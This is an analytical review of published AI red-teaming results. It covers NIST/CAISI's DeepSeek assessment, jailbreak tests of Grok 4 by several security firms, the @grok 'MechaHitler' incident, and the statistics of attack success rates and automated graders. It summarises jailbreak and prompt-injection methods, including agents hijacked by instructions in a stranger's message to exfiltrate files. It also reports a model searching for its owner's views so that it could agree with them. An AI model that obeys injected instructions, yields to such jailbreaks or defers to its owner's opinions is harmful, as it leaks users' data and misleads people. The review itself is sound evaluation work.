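NIST says that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini.

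This surprised people because DeepSeek is known for low prices. A developer's price list shows the cost per token, while CAISI measured the cost of completing the benchmark tasks. A model priced at half as much per token costs 50% more if it needs three times as many tokens to finish a task. Ticong reports that the total included retries and the agent's use of tools. She attributes DeepSeek's higher bill partly to its 64,000-token limit on how much text it could consider at once, and to slower replies (1.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 for the leading American models), which led to extra passes over the same work.

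Some of those limits come from the set-up rather than the model. Whoever hosts an open-weight model decides how much text it can take in and how much hardware to use, and Daily Security Review describes the limits as features of the deployments CAISI tested. The 35% figure also doesn't apply to a company that runs V3.1 on its own computers, because that company pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens.

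CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because it performed at a similar level to V3.1, so the comparison matched models by performance and not by size, as iHLS notes. That is a sensible way to compare prices, because a buyer satisfied with V3.1's results would want to know who sells the same results for less. But NIST's headline on this finding refers to "comparable U.S. models", and the evidence covers only one U.S. model.

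The bigger problem is that the performance and cost findings involve different American models. The press release opens by saying that DeepSeek lags in both, which suggests that one American model was both better and cheaper. GPT-5 beat V3.1 by a wide margin on hacking, but the cheaper model was GPT-5-mini. NIST gives no cost figure for GPT-5, so a reader can't tell what the better performance would cost.

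Some evidence suggests that CAISI did not design its cost comparison to make DeepSeek lose. In 2026 CAISI compared a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.4 mini and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

### Chinese Communist Party narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. It checked whether the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) promotes. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models.

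CAISI (2025) explained its scoring in a December report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for details. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of party talking points that its answer to a question agrees with, averaged over all the questions. For example, an answer that agreed with one of a question's five talking points would score 20%. By December CAISI had added questions and talking points, so its later scores can't be compared with those from September.

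The underlying rates were low. Ticong reports that V3.1 went along with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1's rate was only about twice the American rate, a difference of perhaps five answers out of 190. The ratio of four is closer to the Chinese-language results. Most users outside China would see the smaller difference.

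CAISI ran the weights itself, so these answers must come from the model rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. That is a concern for anyone building products on it, though later research suggests the tendency doesn't always spread to other models trained on its answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a 2026 experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT sells models made this way, though it doesn't use Chinese models to make them.

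### Downloads

According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. A steep rise is to be expected from that starting point, because DeepSeek became famous around then.

A download count is also a loose measure of use, since a downloaded model might sit unused on a laptop or serve a million customers. CAISI also counted queries, which are closer to actual use. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than an American open-weight model received there in its first month, which puts the American figure at around 78 million.

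CAISI also counted modified versions, which other people make by training a published model further. By some measures, public platforms had more modified versions of Chinese models than of models from all the major American companies combined, according to Daily Security Review.

NIST's press release nonetheless lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags. This may be true if everyone who uses ChatGPT is counted, but the release's only adoption figure is the increase of nearly 1,000%, which doesn't support the claim.

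### "Adversary AI" and the critics

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware reported that he also wrote on X that letting adversaries control AI poses serious risks to American security. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. In the press release, the phrase appears in Lutnick's statement and in the list of CAISI's tasks, while the findings refer to DeepSeek or "PRC models".

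Representative Darin LaHood immediately used the report to promote the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, telling Axios he hoped it would win the bill more support from both parties. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that Washington has treated as a security threat.

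The most detailed published attack on the report came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes "uncensored" AI models by removing their refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter, because he builds on open models and thinks users should decide what a model will answer.

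Much of Hartford's essay argues that CAISI found no backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider) or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. He is right, but the press release doesn't claim otherwise. He was responding to people online who said that the report had found some. He also complains that NIST blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights at home, which doesn't. He invites readers to run the model on their own computers and watch the network traffic to see that no data leaves.

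That would be a good test for spyware, but it doesn't address hijacking. In CAISI's test, data leaks because an agent with access to email and files follows instructions in a stranger's message to send them somewhere. DeepSeek gains nothing from this, and running the weights locally, as CAISI did, doesn't prevent it. Hartford sensibly advises developers to test any model for weaknesses and put a separate filter on its inputs and outputs, which fits CAISI's findings better than his essay suggests.

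He also objects that some benchmarks are private, so nobody outside can check them. This is a fair complaint about those benchmarks, because keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers but leaves everyone else having to trust CAISI. The complaint doesn't apply to Cybench or SWE-bench Verified, which are public, and it applies only partly to the hijacking tests, because CAISI published its improved version of AgentDojo for others to use.

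Hartford writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI gave no method. This misreads the report, which compared the cost of completing tasks and explained how CAISI had picked the American model. The better objection is that CAISI compared only one pair of models, which is too few to support a general claim about DeepSeek's prices.

Hartford's criticism of the political testing is stronger. CAISI tested only whether models repeat the Chinese government's claims, so its results can't show whether American models repeat the US government's. He says that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, which may explain the finding but doesn't make the misleading answers accurate. A broader test of political bias would have been more useful to readers outside the United States, but it would have gone beyond what the Action Plan asked CAISI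 to do.

His strongest criticism is that CAISI left out open models such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, which he argues would have shown a general weakness of open models, not a problem with DeepSeek. He overlooks that gpt-oss, one of the four American models, is open-weight. Elsewhere in the essay he calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. If NIST's 8% is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. Either it resisted this particular jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's models did, or CAISI left it out of that comparison.

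One open model is still a small sample, and it comes from a company with a large safety team. Cisco's January test supports Hartford here, because Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. CAISI's results show that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than the leading American ones in September 2025, but not that DeepSeek was worse than other companies that release open models.

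## What did outside testers find in Grok 4?

In July 2025, SplxAI, a company that tests and protects AI systems, found that Grok 4 without a system prompt failed to resist more than 99% of the company's security and safety attacks. With a short system prompt, it resisted more than 90% of them. SplxAI published these results on 14 July, five days after the launch. By then NeuralTrust, another security firm, had jailbroken Grok 4 and obtained instructions for illegal activities, according to the OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods*.

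Other testers reported failure rates as low as 11%. Two of the companies also blamed Grok 4, almost certainly wrongly, for antisemitic posts that appeared on X the day before its release.

### SplxAI's three levels

SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios at three levels of protection for *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025). At the first level, Grok 4 received only the user's messages, with no system prompt. At the second, it got a basic system prompt for a chatbot in the finance industry. At the third, SplxAI's own software had rewritten that prompt to make it harder to attack.

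Each score is the percentage of attacks the model resisted. "Security" covers attacks such as jailbreaks and attempts to access sensitive data, "safety" covers harmful content, and "business alignment" covers behavior such as staying on topic and not promoting a competitor.

| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
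| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Jailbreaking Grok 4 took very little skill when it had no system prompt. On the third test run, SplxAI used a jailbreak that had been public for more than a year, and the model produced instructions for violence, including a guide to making an explosive.

The zeros for business alignment mean nothing, because a model can't stick to a company's business if nobody has told it what the business is. SPLX, as the company later called itself, had stopped scoring that category without a system prompt by October 2025, when it published *How Safe Is Anthropic's "Safest" Model?*

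The hardened scores are also weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks that SplxAI's software hasn't tested. The software, which SplxAI sells, finds the attacks that worked, rewrites the prompt and tests again until the model resists them. A score of 100 on those same attacks is therefore close to guaranteed.

### What the jump means for a company using the API

A company that uses Grok 4 through the API can write its own system prompt or leave it blank. SplxAI associates a blank prompt with hobbyists' scripts and badly configured accounts, and the basic prompt with a standard commercial chatbot. Most companies should therefore expect results closer to the third row of the table than the first. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* described the need for customers to add their own protections as "bring your own security". Some of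 those customers were federal agencies, as xAI had announced on the day of SplxAI's report that Grok 4 was available to the US government.

SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), which used the same three levels, describes the basic prompt as based on the security instructions that software companies in finance usually write, so a shoe shop that tells Grok only to be friendly and answer questions about shoes might get much worse results. Even with the basic prompt, about one security attack in eleven worked, which is a lot for a chatbot that strangers can attack as often as they like.

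A system prompt also protects a company only against misuse by people who use its chatbot. A criminal can open an API account, leave the system prompt blank and use the model in the first row, unless xAI notices and stops him.

### How Grok 4 compared with other models

SplxAI's report compared Grok 4 only with GPT-4o, which was more than a year old. SplxAI named Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as Grok 4's rivals but tested neither. It also scored GPT-4o only without a system prompt, so readers couldn't tell how the two models compared in the set-up most companies use.

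The company filled some of these gaps over the next few weeks. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), published three days after the Grok report, covers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) covers GPT-5 and includes GPT-4o results at all three levels. Its *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) followed later in August. GLM-4.5, in the table below, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

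| Model | Security, no prompt | Security, basic prompt | Safety, no prompt | Safety, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 90.74 | 0.42 | 98.81 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.55 | 44.56 | 4.47 | 65.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.63 | 67.98 | 39.72 | 99.20 |
| GPT-5 | 2.26 | 43.27 | 13.57 | 57.15 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 81.95 | 52.37 | 20.06 | 94.54 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.64 | 54.11 | 5.37 | 98.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78.61 | 53.27 | 26.63 | 99.30 |

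Without a prompt, Grok 4 had the lowest safety score, but three other models also scored below 3 on security. One of them was GPT-5, which more than 400 external testers and experts had worked on before its release, according to CyberScoop. So near-zero security scores without a prompt aren't limited to Grok 4 or to developers that skip outside testing. With a basic prompt, Grok 4 had the highest security score of all seven models, 23 points above Claude Sonnet 4. Neither the news coverage nor SplxAI's headline, which called Grok 4 a "total safety failure", mentioned this result.

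Some of these differences may come from changes in the test. GPT-4o's security score without a prompt rose from 33.78 in July to 81.95 in August, and SPLX didn't explain why. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Grok 4 in the original report. GPT-4o's safety score barely changed, so the safety comparison is more reliable.

The levels also don't use exactly the same attacks. SPLX acknowledged in its Opus 4.1 report that some attacks, such as trying to extract the system prompt, are possible only when there is one, and gave this as the reason Opus 4.1 scored lower on security with a basic prompt than without. The rise in Grok 4's security score from 0.30 to 90.74 therefore reflects both the prompt and a change in the attacks. The effect of the prompt must still be very large, because the added attacks were supposed to be harder.

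### Holistic AI's 300 prompts

Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports a smaller and simpler test. The company, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems, sent three sets of 100 prompts to Grok 4 through the API, and people marked each answer safe or unsafe. (SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025) gives the total as 100 prompts, but Holistic AI is clear that each set had 100.)

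Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 90 of 100 jailbreak prompts. It also gave unsafe answers to 15 of 100 openly malicious requests, on subjects such as hate speech, violence and fraud, and to 11 of 100 straightforward harmful requests, on subjects such as misinformation and bias. With sets this small, the difference between 11 and 15 could easily be chance, but the difference between 15 and 90 is too large for that.

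These results show that Grok 4 had safety training that usually worked when nobody tried to get around it. That is hard to reconcile with SplxAI's safety score of 0.42 unless nearly all of SplxAI's attacks used some trick. This seems likely, since its reports describe jailbreaks, disguised text and manipulation.

Holistic AI says that Grok 4 did significantly worse than leading models on the same tests. Its earlier audits are consistent with this, though they used an older set of 37 jailbreaks. In Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted all 37, GPT-4.5 resisted 36, DeepSeek R1 resisted 12, and Grok 3, Grok 4's predecessor, resisted one. Of R1's 27 unsafe answers to the full set of 237 prompts, 25 must have been to jailbreaks and two to the 200 ordinary harmful requests. Grok 4 gave 26 unsafe answers to its 200 ordinary requests. The prompts weren't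 the same, but Grok 4 seems to have been worse than R1 at refusing even plain requests.

### Promptfoo's 39 categories

Promptfoo ran more than 1,600 probes on Grok 4 in 39 categories and reported an average pass rate of 28.2%. Pass rates ranged from 0%, on two collections of prompt injections (instructions written to override a model's existing ones), to 64%, on a test of whether endless repetition makes the model leak its training data. The most worrying result was an 11% pass rate on content about child exploitation.

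Promptfoo's average combines very different kinds of failure, including weapons of mass destruction and self-harm, but also profanity, political opinions and making promises on a company's behalf. Swearing at a customer is embarrassing, but it is far less serious than helping someone harm a child, so the two shouldn't be averaged together.

Promptfoo's report also contains two sets of figures for the same four groups of tests. In one set, the pass rate is 50% for "security and access control" and 39% for "brand". In the other, the figures are 77% and 66%, which can't be ordinary averages of the category pass rates because no category scored above 64.44%. The first set fits the overall average much better.

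### Why the figures run from 99% to 11%

One more study helps to fill in the middle of the range. Fitoussy and Zhang (2025), in *Mapping the Safety Gradient*, had specialists in fields such as chemistry, psychology and cybersecurity write prompts, and tried them on five models. They rated 57.7% of Grok 4's answers harmful, compared with 33.1% for Llama 4 Scout, 25.8% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Claude Opus 4.1. With these results added, the figures for Grok 4 look like this:

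| Tester | What Grok 4 faced | Share failed |
|---|---|---|
| SplxAI | Safety attacks, no system prompt | 99.6% |
| Holistic AI | Jailbreaks | 90% |
| Promptfoo | Probes in 39 categories | about 72% |
| Fitoussy and Zhang | Prompts written by specialists | 57.7% |
| Holistic AI | Openly malicious requests | 15% |
| Holistic AI | Other harmful requests | 11% |
| SplxAI | Safety attacks, basic system prompt | 1.2% |

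Most of the range comes from whether testers disguise the request and whether they give the model a system prompt. Holistic AI's results isolate the effect of disguising requests, since it tested the same model in the same way and got 90% with jailbreaks and 11% without. SplxAI's results come close to isolating the effect of the system prompt.

The choice of harmful requests also affects the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collects a Stanford University project's scores for Grok 4 and its competitors on five standard safety tests, where 1 is the best possible score. Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco used on R1. That was the lowest score among the six models (R1 got 0.47). Grok 4 scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four tests.

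One of those four, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, consists of 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI model. Grok 4 scored 0.96 on it, but all six models scored at least 0.96, so the test is now too easy to distinguish between them. xAI could truthfully cite Grok 4's average of 0.84 on Stanford's safety tests, while a critic could cite its score of 0.40.

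Testers mean different things by "jailbreak." Jailbreaks were the most effective of the three kinds of prompt Holistic AI used, but Fitoussy and Zhang found them among the least effective of theirs, with Grok 4 answering 57% of them safely. Grok 4 did far worse when a specialist presented the request as legitimate professional or academic work, giving highly unsafe answers 68% of the time.

The attacker's persistence and the model's settings can also change the result. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, without a system prompt. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 24% of the time when the model could reason before answering and 34% when it couldn't. When the attacker could keep talking and adapt to the replies, the rates were 43% with reasoning and 88% without.

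*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold between four models, and xAI's Grok 4.5 was one of the two cheapest to jailbreak.

Grok 4's 11% and 15% failure rates are the relevant ones for a company worried about ordinary customers making ugly requests, though such a company would probably see lower rates with a decent system prompt. The 90% and 99% rates are more relevant to anyone worried about a determined person with an API account.

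### Which system made the antisemitic posts?

On 8 July 2025, @grok, a bot account on X that replies to posts mentioning it, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that evening that xAI was already trying to remove the posts.

Holistic AI attributed the posts to Grok 4 and wrote that xAI could have found and fixed the model's flaws before launch through thorough adversarial testing. SiliconANGLE made a similar claim in its headline, and SplxAI also referred to "Grok 4's recent antisemitic meltdown". But xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, a day after the posts.

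The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes a reply from that day in which the bot wrote that "Grok 4 hasn't launched yet". Chatbots are often wrong about themselves, so this is weak evidence, but it matches the launch date. xAI's explanation doesn't name the model behind the bot. xAI could in theory have connected Grok 4 to the bot before announcing it, but nothing in its account suggests that it did. Grok 3 is the most likely candidate because it was xAI's main public model at the time.

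xAI blamed the bot's instructions. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally added an old set of instructions to the ones the bot was using. Among other things, they told it not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI's staff found that these lines led the bot to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

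xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which is only partly convincing. None of the lines it blamed mention Jews or Hitler. A model with firmer limits might have followed them and been rude without praising a dictator.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also changed the bot's instructions earlier, over the holiday weekend before the posts, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported another new instruction, which told the bot to assume that the media are biased. Nobody outside xAI can separate the effects of these changes from those of the 7 July update or of training, which Czopek thought probably contributed too.

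### Would red teaming have prevented the posts?

Holistic AI's claim is wrong as stated, because testing Grok 4 before its launch would not have changed what another system posted the day before.

xAI's account counts against a better version of the claim, that red teaming the bot itself would have prevented the posts. The company says it had already done this. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, includes a passage saying that the company red teams every new model after connecting it to the bot, simulating the kinds of people who post on X. Nobody has confirmed this independently, but if it's true, the faulty instructions arrived after the red teaming, through a change to the software around the model.

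xAI also says it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, so either the 7 July update skipped that step or the tests missed the problem. The statement doesn't say which.

The remedy is to repeat the tests on the complete system after every change, including changes that don't touch the model. This probably wouldn't have been difficult. Once the posts appeared, xAI's staff experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and after the fix they replayed the threads that had triggered the posts. Similar simulations on 7 July would have had a good chance of exposing the problem. SplxAI's checklist for companies includes this kind of repeat testing, with Grok as its example, and Holistic AI recommends continuous monitoring, which might have shortened the 16-hour incident.

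Holistic AI could have made a stronger argument by citing its own *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* from February 2025, in which 36 of 37 jailbreaks succeeded. If Grok 3 was behind the bot, xAI had more than four months' public warning that users could easily talk the model out of its rules. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, which is close to what the audit measured. But Engadget reported that some of the posts contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, and a jailbreak test wouldn't find those.

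Grok 4 had a related problem. xAI said on 15 July that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company also said that when users asked the model what it thought about something, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree with them. xAI changed the system prompts to stop both. Before launch, testers could hardly have found the surname problem in that form, because the meme was only a day old when Grok 4 came out. But they could have found the searches for Musk's opinions by asking the model for its views on a few controversial subjects.

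## How far can these results be trusted and compared?

Testers reported attack success rates of 100%, 45% and 12% for R1, and failure rates from about 1% to more than 99% for Grok 4. Most of that spread comes from differences between the tests, so percentages from different testers can't be compared directly. Comparisons between models within a single test are more reliable, provided the gap is wide. Chance or grading errors can't explain the gap between 94% and 8% that CAISI found for jailbreaks, but they could explain Cisco's gap between 100% and 96%.

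### Sample size

If Cisco had drawn a different random 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests, it would probably have measured slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well.

For R1 the arithmetic is short. Suppose Cisco's software could jailbreak R1 on a share *p* of all such requests. The chance of 50 successes in 50 is then *p* multiplied by itself 50 times. That chance is 0.5% if *p* is 90%, and 2.7% if *p* is 93%. The exact method puts the lower limit where the chance is 2.5%, which happens at 92.9%, so R1's interval runs from about 93% to 100%. The same method gives these intervals for all six models:

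| Model | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 15% to 40% |

Cisco's study can't show whether R1 was more vulnerable than Llama. Their results differed on only two requests, and if the models were equally vulnerable, both differences would go the same way half the time. The study does show that both were more vulnerable than o1-preview, whose upper limit of 40% is far below Llama's lower limit of 86%. R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o too, because their results differed on seven requests, all in the same direction, which would happen only once in 64 times if the models were equally vulnerable.

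Some of the other tests were much smaller. Adversa AI's four successes in four attempts on R1 are consistent with any true success rate from about 40% to 100%. Arrieta and colleagues got 151 unsafe answers out of 1,260, which gives a much narrower interval, from 10% to 14%. But a large sample reduces only the error due to chance. They tested a 70-billion-parameter relative of R1 with automatically generated prompts, so their interval doesn't describe the full model, and testing more prompts wouldn't have changed that.

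The government institutes sometimes publish this uncertainty themselves. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new Moonshot AI model for hacking ability. They warned in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that their overall estimate had a wider interval than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

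### Choice of attack

A success rate that counts requests rather than attacks, as Cisco's did, rises with the number of attempts per request. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

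Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a real comparison. The inventors of one jailbreak method reported an 89% success rate, against 31% for an older method. For each request, they had collected 392 answers with their own method and used the most harmful-looking one, but collected only one answer with the older method. Chouldechova's team also sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama model 50 times each. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the grader marked as harmful.

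The same formula suggests that Cisco's any-success rate for R1 and Enkrypt AI's single-test rate are closer than they look. The table shows what Enkrypt AI's rates would become if a tester could make ten independent attempts at each request:

| Model | Enkrypt AI, single tests | Calculated for ten attempts | Cisco, any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 45% | 99.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 86% | 86% |
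| o1 | 4% | 34% | 26% (o1-preview) |

The close match is partly luck. Ten is just a number of attempts that fits, and real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, the calculation shows that "11 times more likely" and "100% against 26%" could describe the same two models. R1 is 11 times as likely as o1 to fail with one attempt and three times as likely with ten.

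A tester also has to choose an attack. Using the same one on every model is unfair to models that happen to be weak against it. CAISI's 2026 reports instead use whichever attack from a fixed set works best against each model, as a criminal would. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, the set contains 31 public attacks for hijacking and 30 public jailbreaks for malicious hacking requests.

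Reporting only the best attack's score can overstate its success rate, because the top score is partly due to luck. Suppose each of 31 attacks really works 10% of the time, and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. Any one attack has a 4% chance of succeeding five times or more, but there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the 31 will. A tester who published the best score would then report a success rate of 25% or more, when the true rate is 10%.

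CAISI avoids this in its hijacking test by choosing the best attack on a development set of scenarios and then measuring that attack's success on a separate test set, so a lucky result in the first round doesn't inflate the reported rate. CAISI describes no such split for its jailbreak test, which has only 30 requests, so those rates could be somewhat too high.

Developers can train models to resist public attacks, so CAISI also runs software that searches for new attacks on each model. CAISI plots the success rate against the number of attacks tried, so it doesn't have to choose a single number of attempts. However, the GLM-5.2 report covers only one harmful task, delivered in one way.

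CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the tougher models often worked on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. So a claim that a model can't be hijacked is almost certainly wrong, but ranking models by how well they resist hijacking can still be useful.

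### What counts as a harmful answer

A model might agree to help and then produce something vague or useless, and Cisco's count of "affirmative" answers can't reveal the difference.

CAISI now measures detail separately. Graders first decide whether the model fully complied, then measure what percentage of the keywords relevant to the request appear in the answer. The extra measure changed the assessment of GLM-5.2, because the best jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI's biology test doesn't assess accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would score highly.

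Testers can also check whether a jailbroken model can still do difficult work. *Security Stress Test*, from FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Jailbreak success rates alone, like those for R1 in early 2025, don't show whether a model keeps its abilities.

The requests can be as much of a problem as the answers, because some are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 "harmful" requests in their experiment from another study, and found that they included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

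### Errors by automatic graders

People can't read every answer in a large test, so software usually marks them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automatic graders with human judgements of 596 answers to HarmBench requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority decided. Precision is the share of answers flagged by the grader that people also thought harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader caught. People judged about 45% of the answers harmful, and Gao's figures imply that the graders would have reported very different rates for the same answers:

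| Grader | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last three are small, general-purpose models, and Gao tried only one set of instructions on them. Larger graders may do much better. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), one matched human experts' judgments on 234 of 270 answers but missed 26 harmful ones, about 13% of those the experts identified.

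Errors in the other direction, where a grader marks harmless answers as harmful, can be worse. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 answers that one grader had marked as harmful after attacks on four open-weight models. People agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a grader thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

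Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found them little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's study, was right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to unaltered requests. Both results can be true because Schwinn and colleagues had excluded every answer that the first grader considered safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to grade. Graders are therefore probably much better than chance on a typical set of answers, but unreliable on the difficult ones.

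In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the graders undercounted harmful answers. A person labelled 618 answers, mostly ones on which the graders had been split or undecided, and judged 494 harmful, whereas the graders had judged 402 harmful. Using the person's labels raised attack success rates across the whole experiment by no more than 6 percentage points.

Comparisons between models depend most on whether the grader makes the same mistakes on each. In Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, the reported rate of harmful answers is the true rate times the share of harmful answers the grader catches, plus the share of answers that are harmless times the share of those it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of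 its harmless ones, it reports a rate of 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it reports 60%.

That 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader, and models do differ in ways that could cause such a gap. In tests by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025), changing only the style of the answers raised a grader's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 points. A grader might therefore rate one developer's model as safer than it is because of its polite house style. This is a reason to distrust modest gaps between developers' models when the tester hasn't checked the grader on each one.

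Cisco's results are less exposed to software marking errors because people verified the jailbreaks its software found. At Holistic AI, people marked all the answers. Enkrypt AI's ratio of 2.5 between R1 and GPT-4o would be more vulnerable to these errors if software did the marking.

### Weights, API or app

According to the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used cloud services to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for its 2026 security and safeguard tests, with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran Z.ai's and DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, with no added filters, as a company hosting those models might. CAISI didn't query the Chinese developers' own APIs and warned that doing so "may lead to different results", especially for security and safeguards.

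But DeepSeek's own API is not necessarily safer. FAR.AI ran all its attacks on V4 Pro through that API, and they succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject.

Someone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI describes its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound. A low jailbreak rate is reassuring for a company that wants to offer such a model to customers, but the model's refusals do little to stop a skilled criminal with a powerful computer.

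The access route also affects how to read the Grok 4 results. SplxAI could test the model with a blank system prompt only through the API, because xAI writes the instructions for its own products. Testing the API alone would have missed the faulty instructions behind the @grok posts.

### What the testers stand to gain

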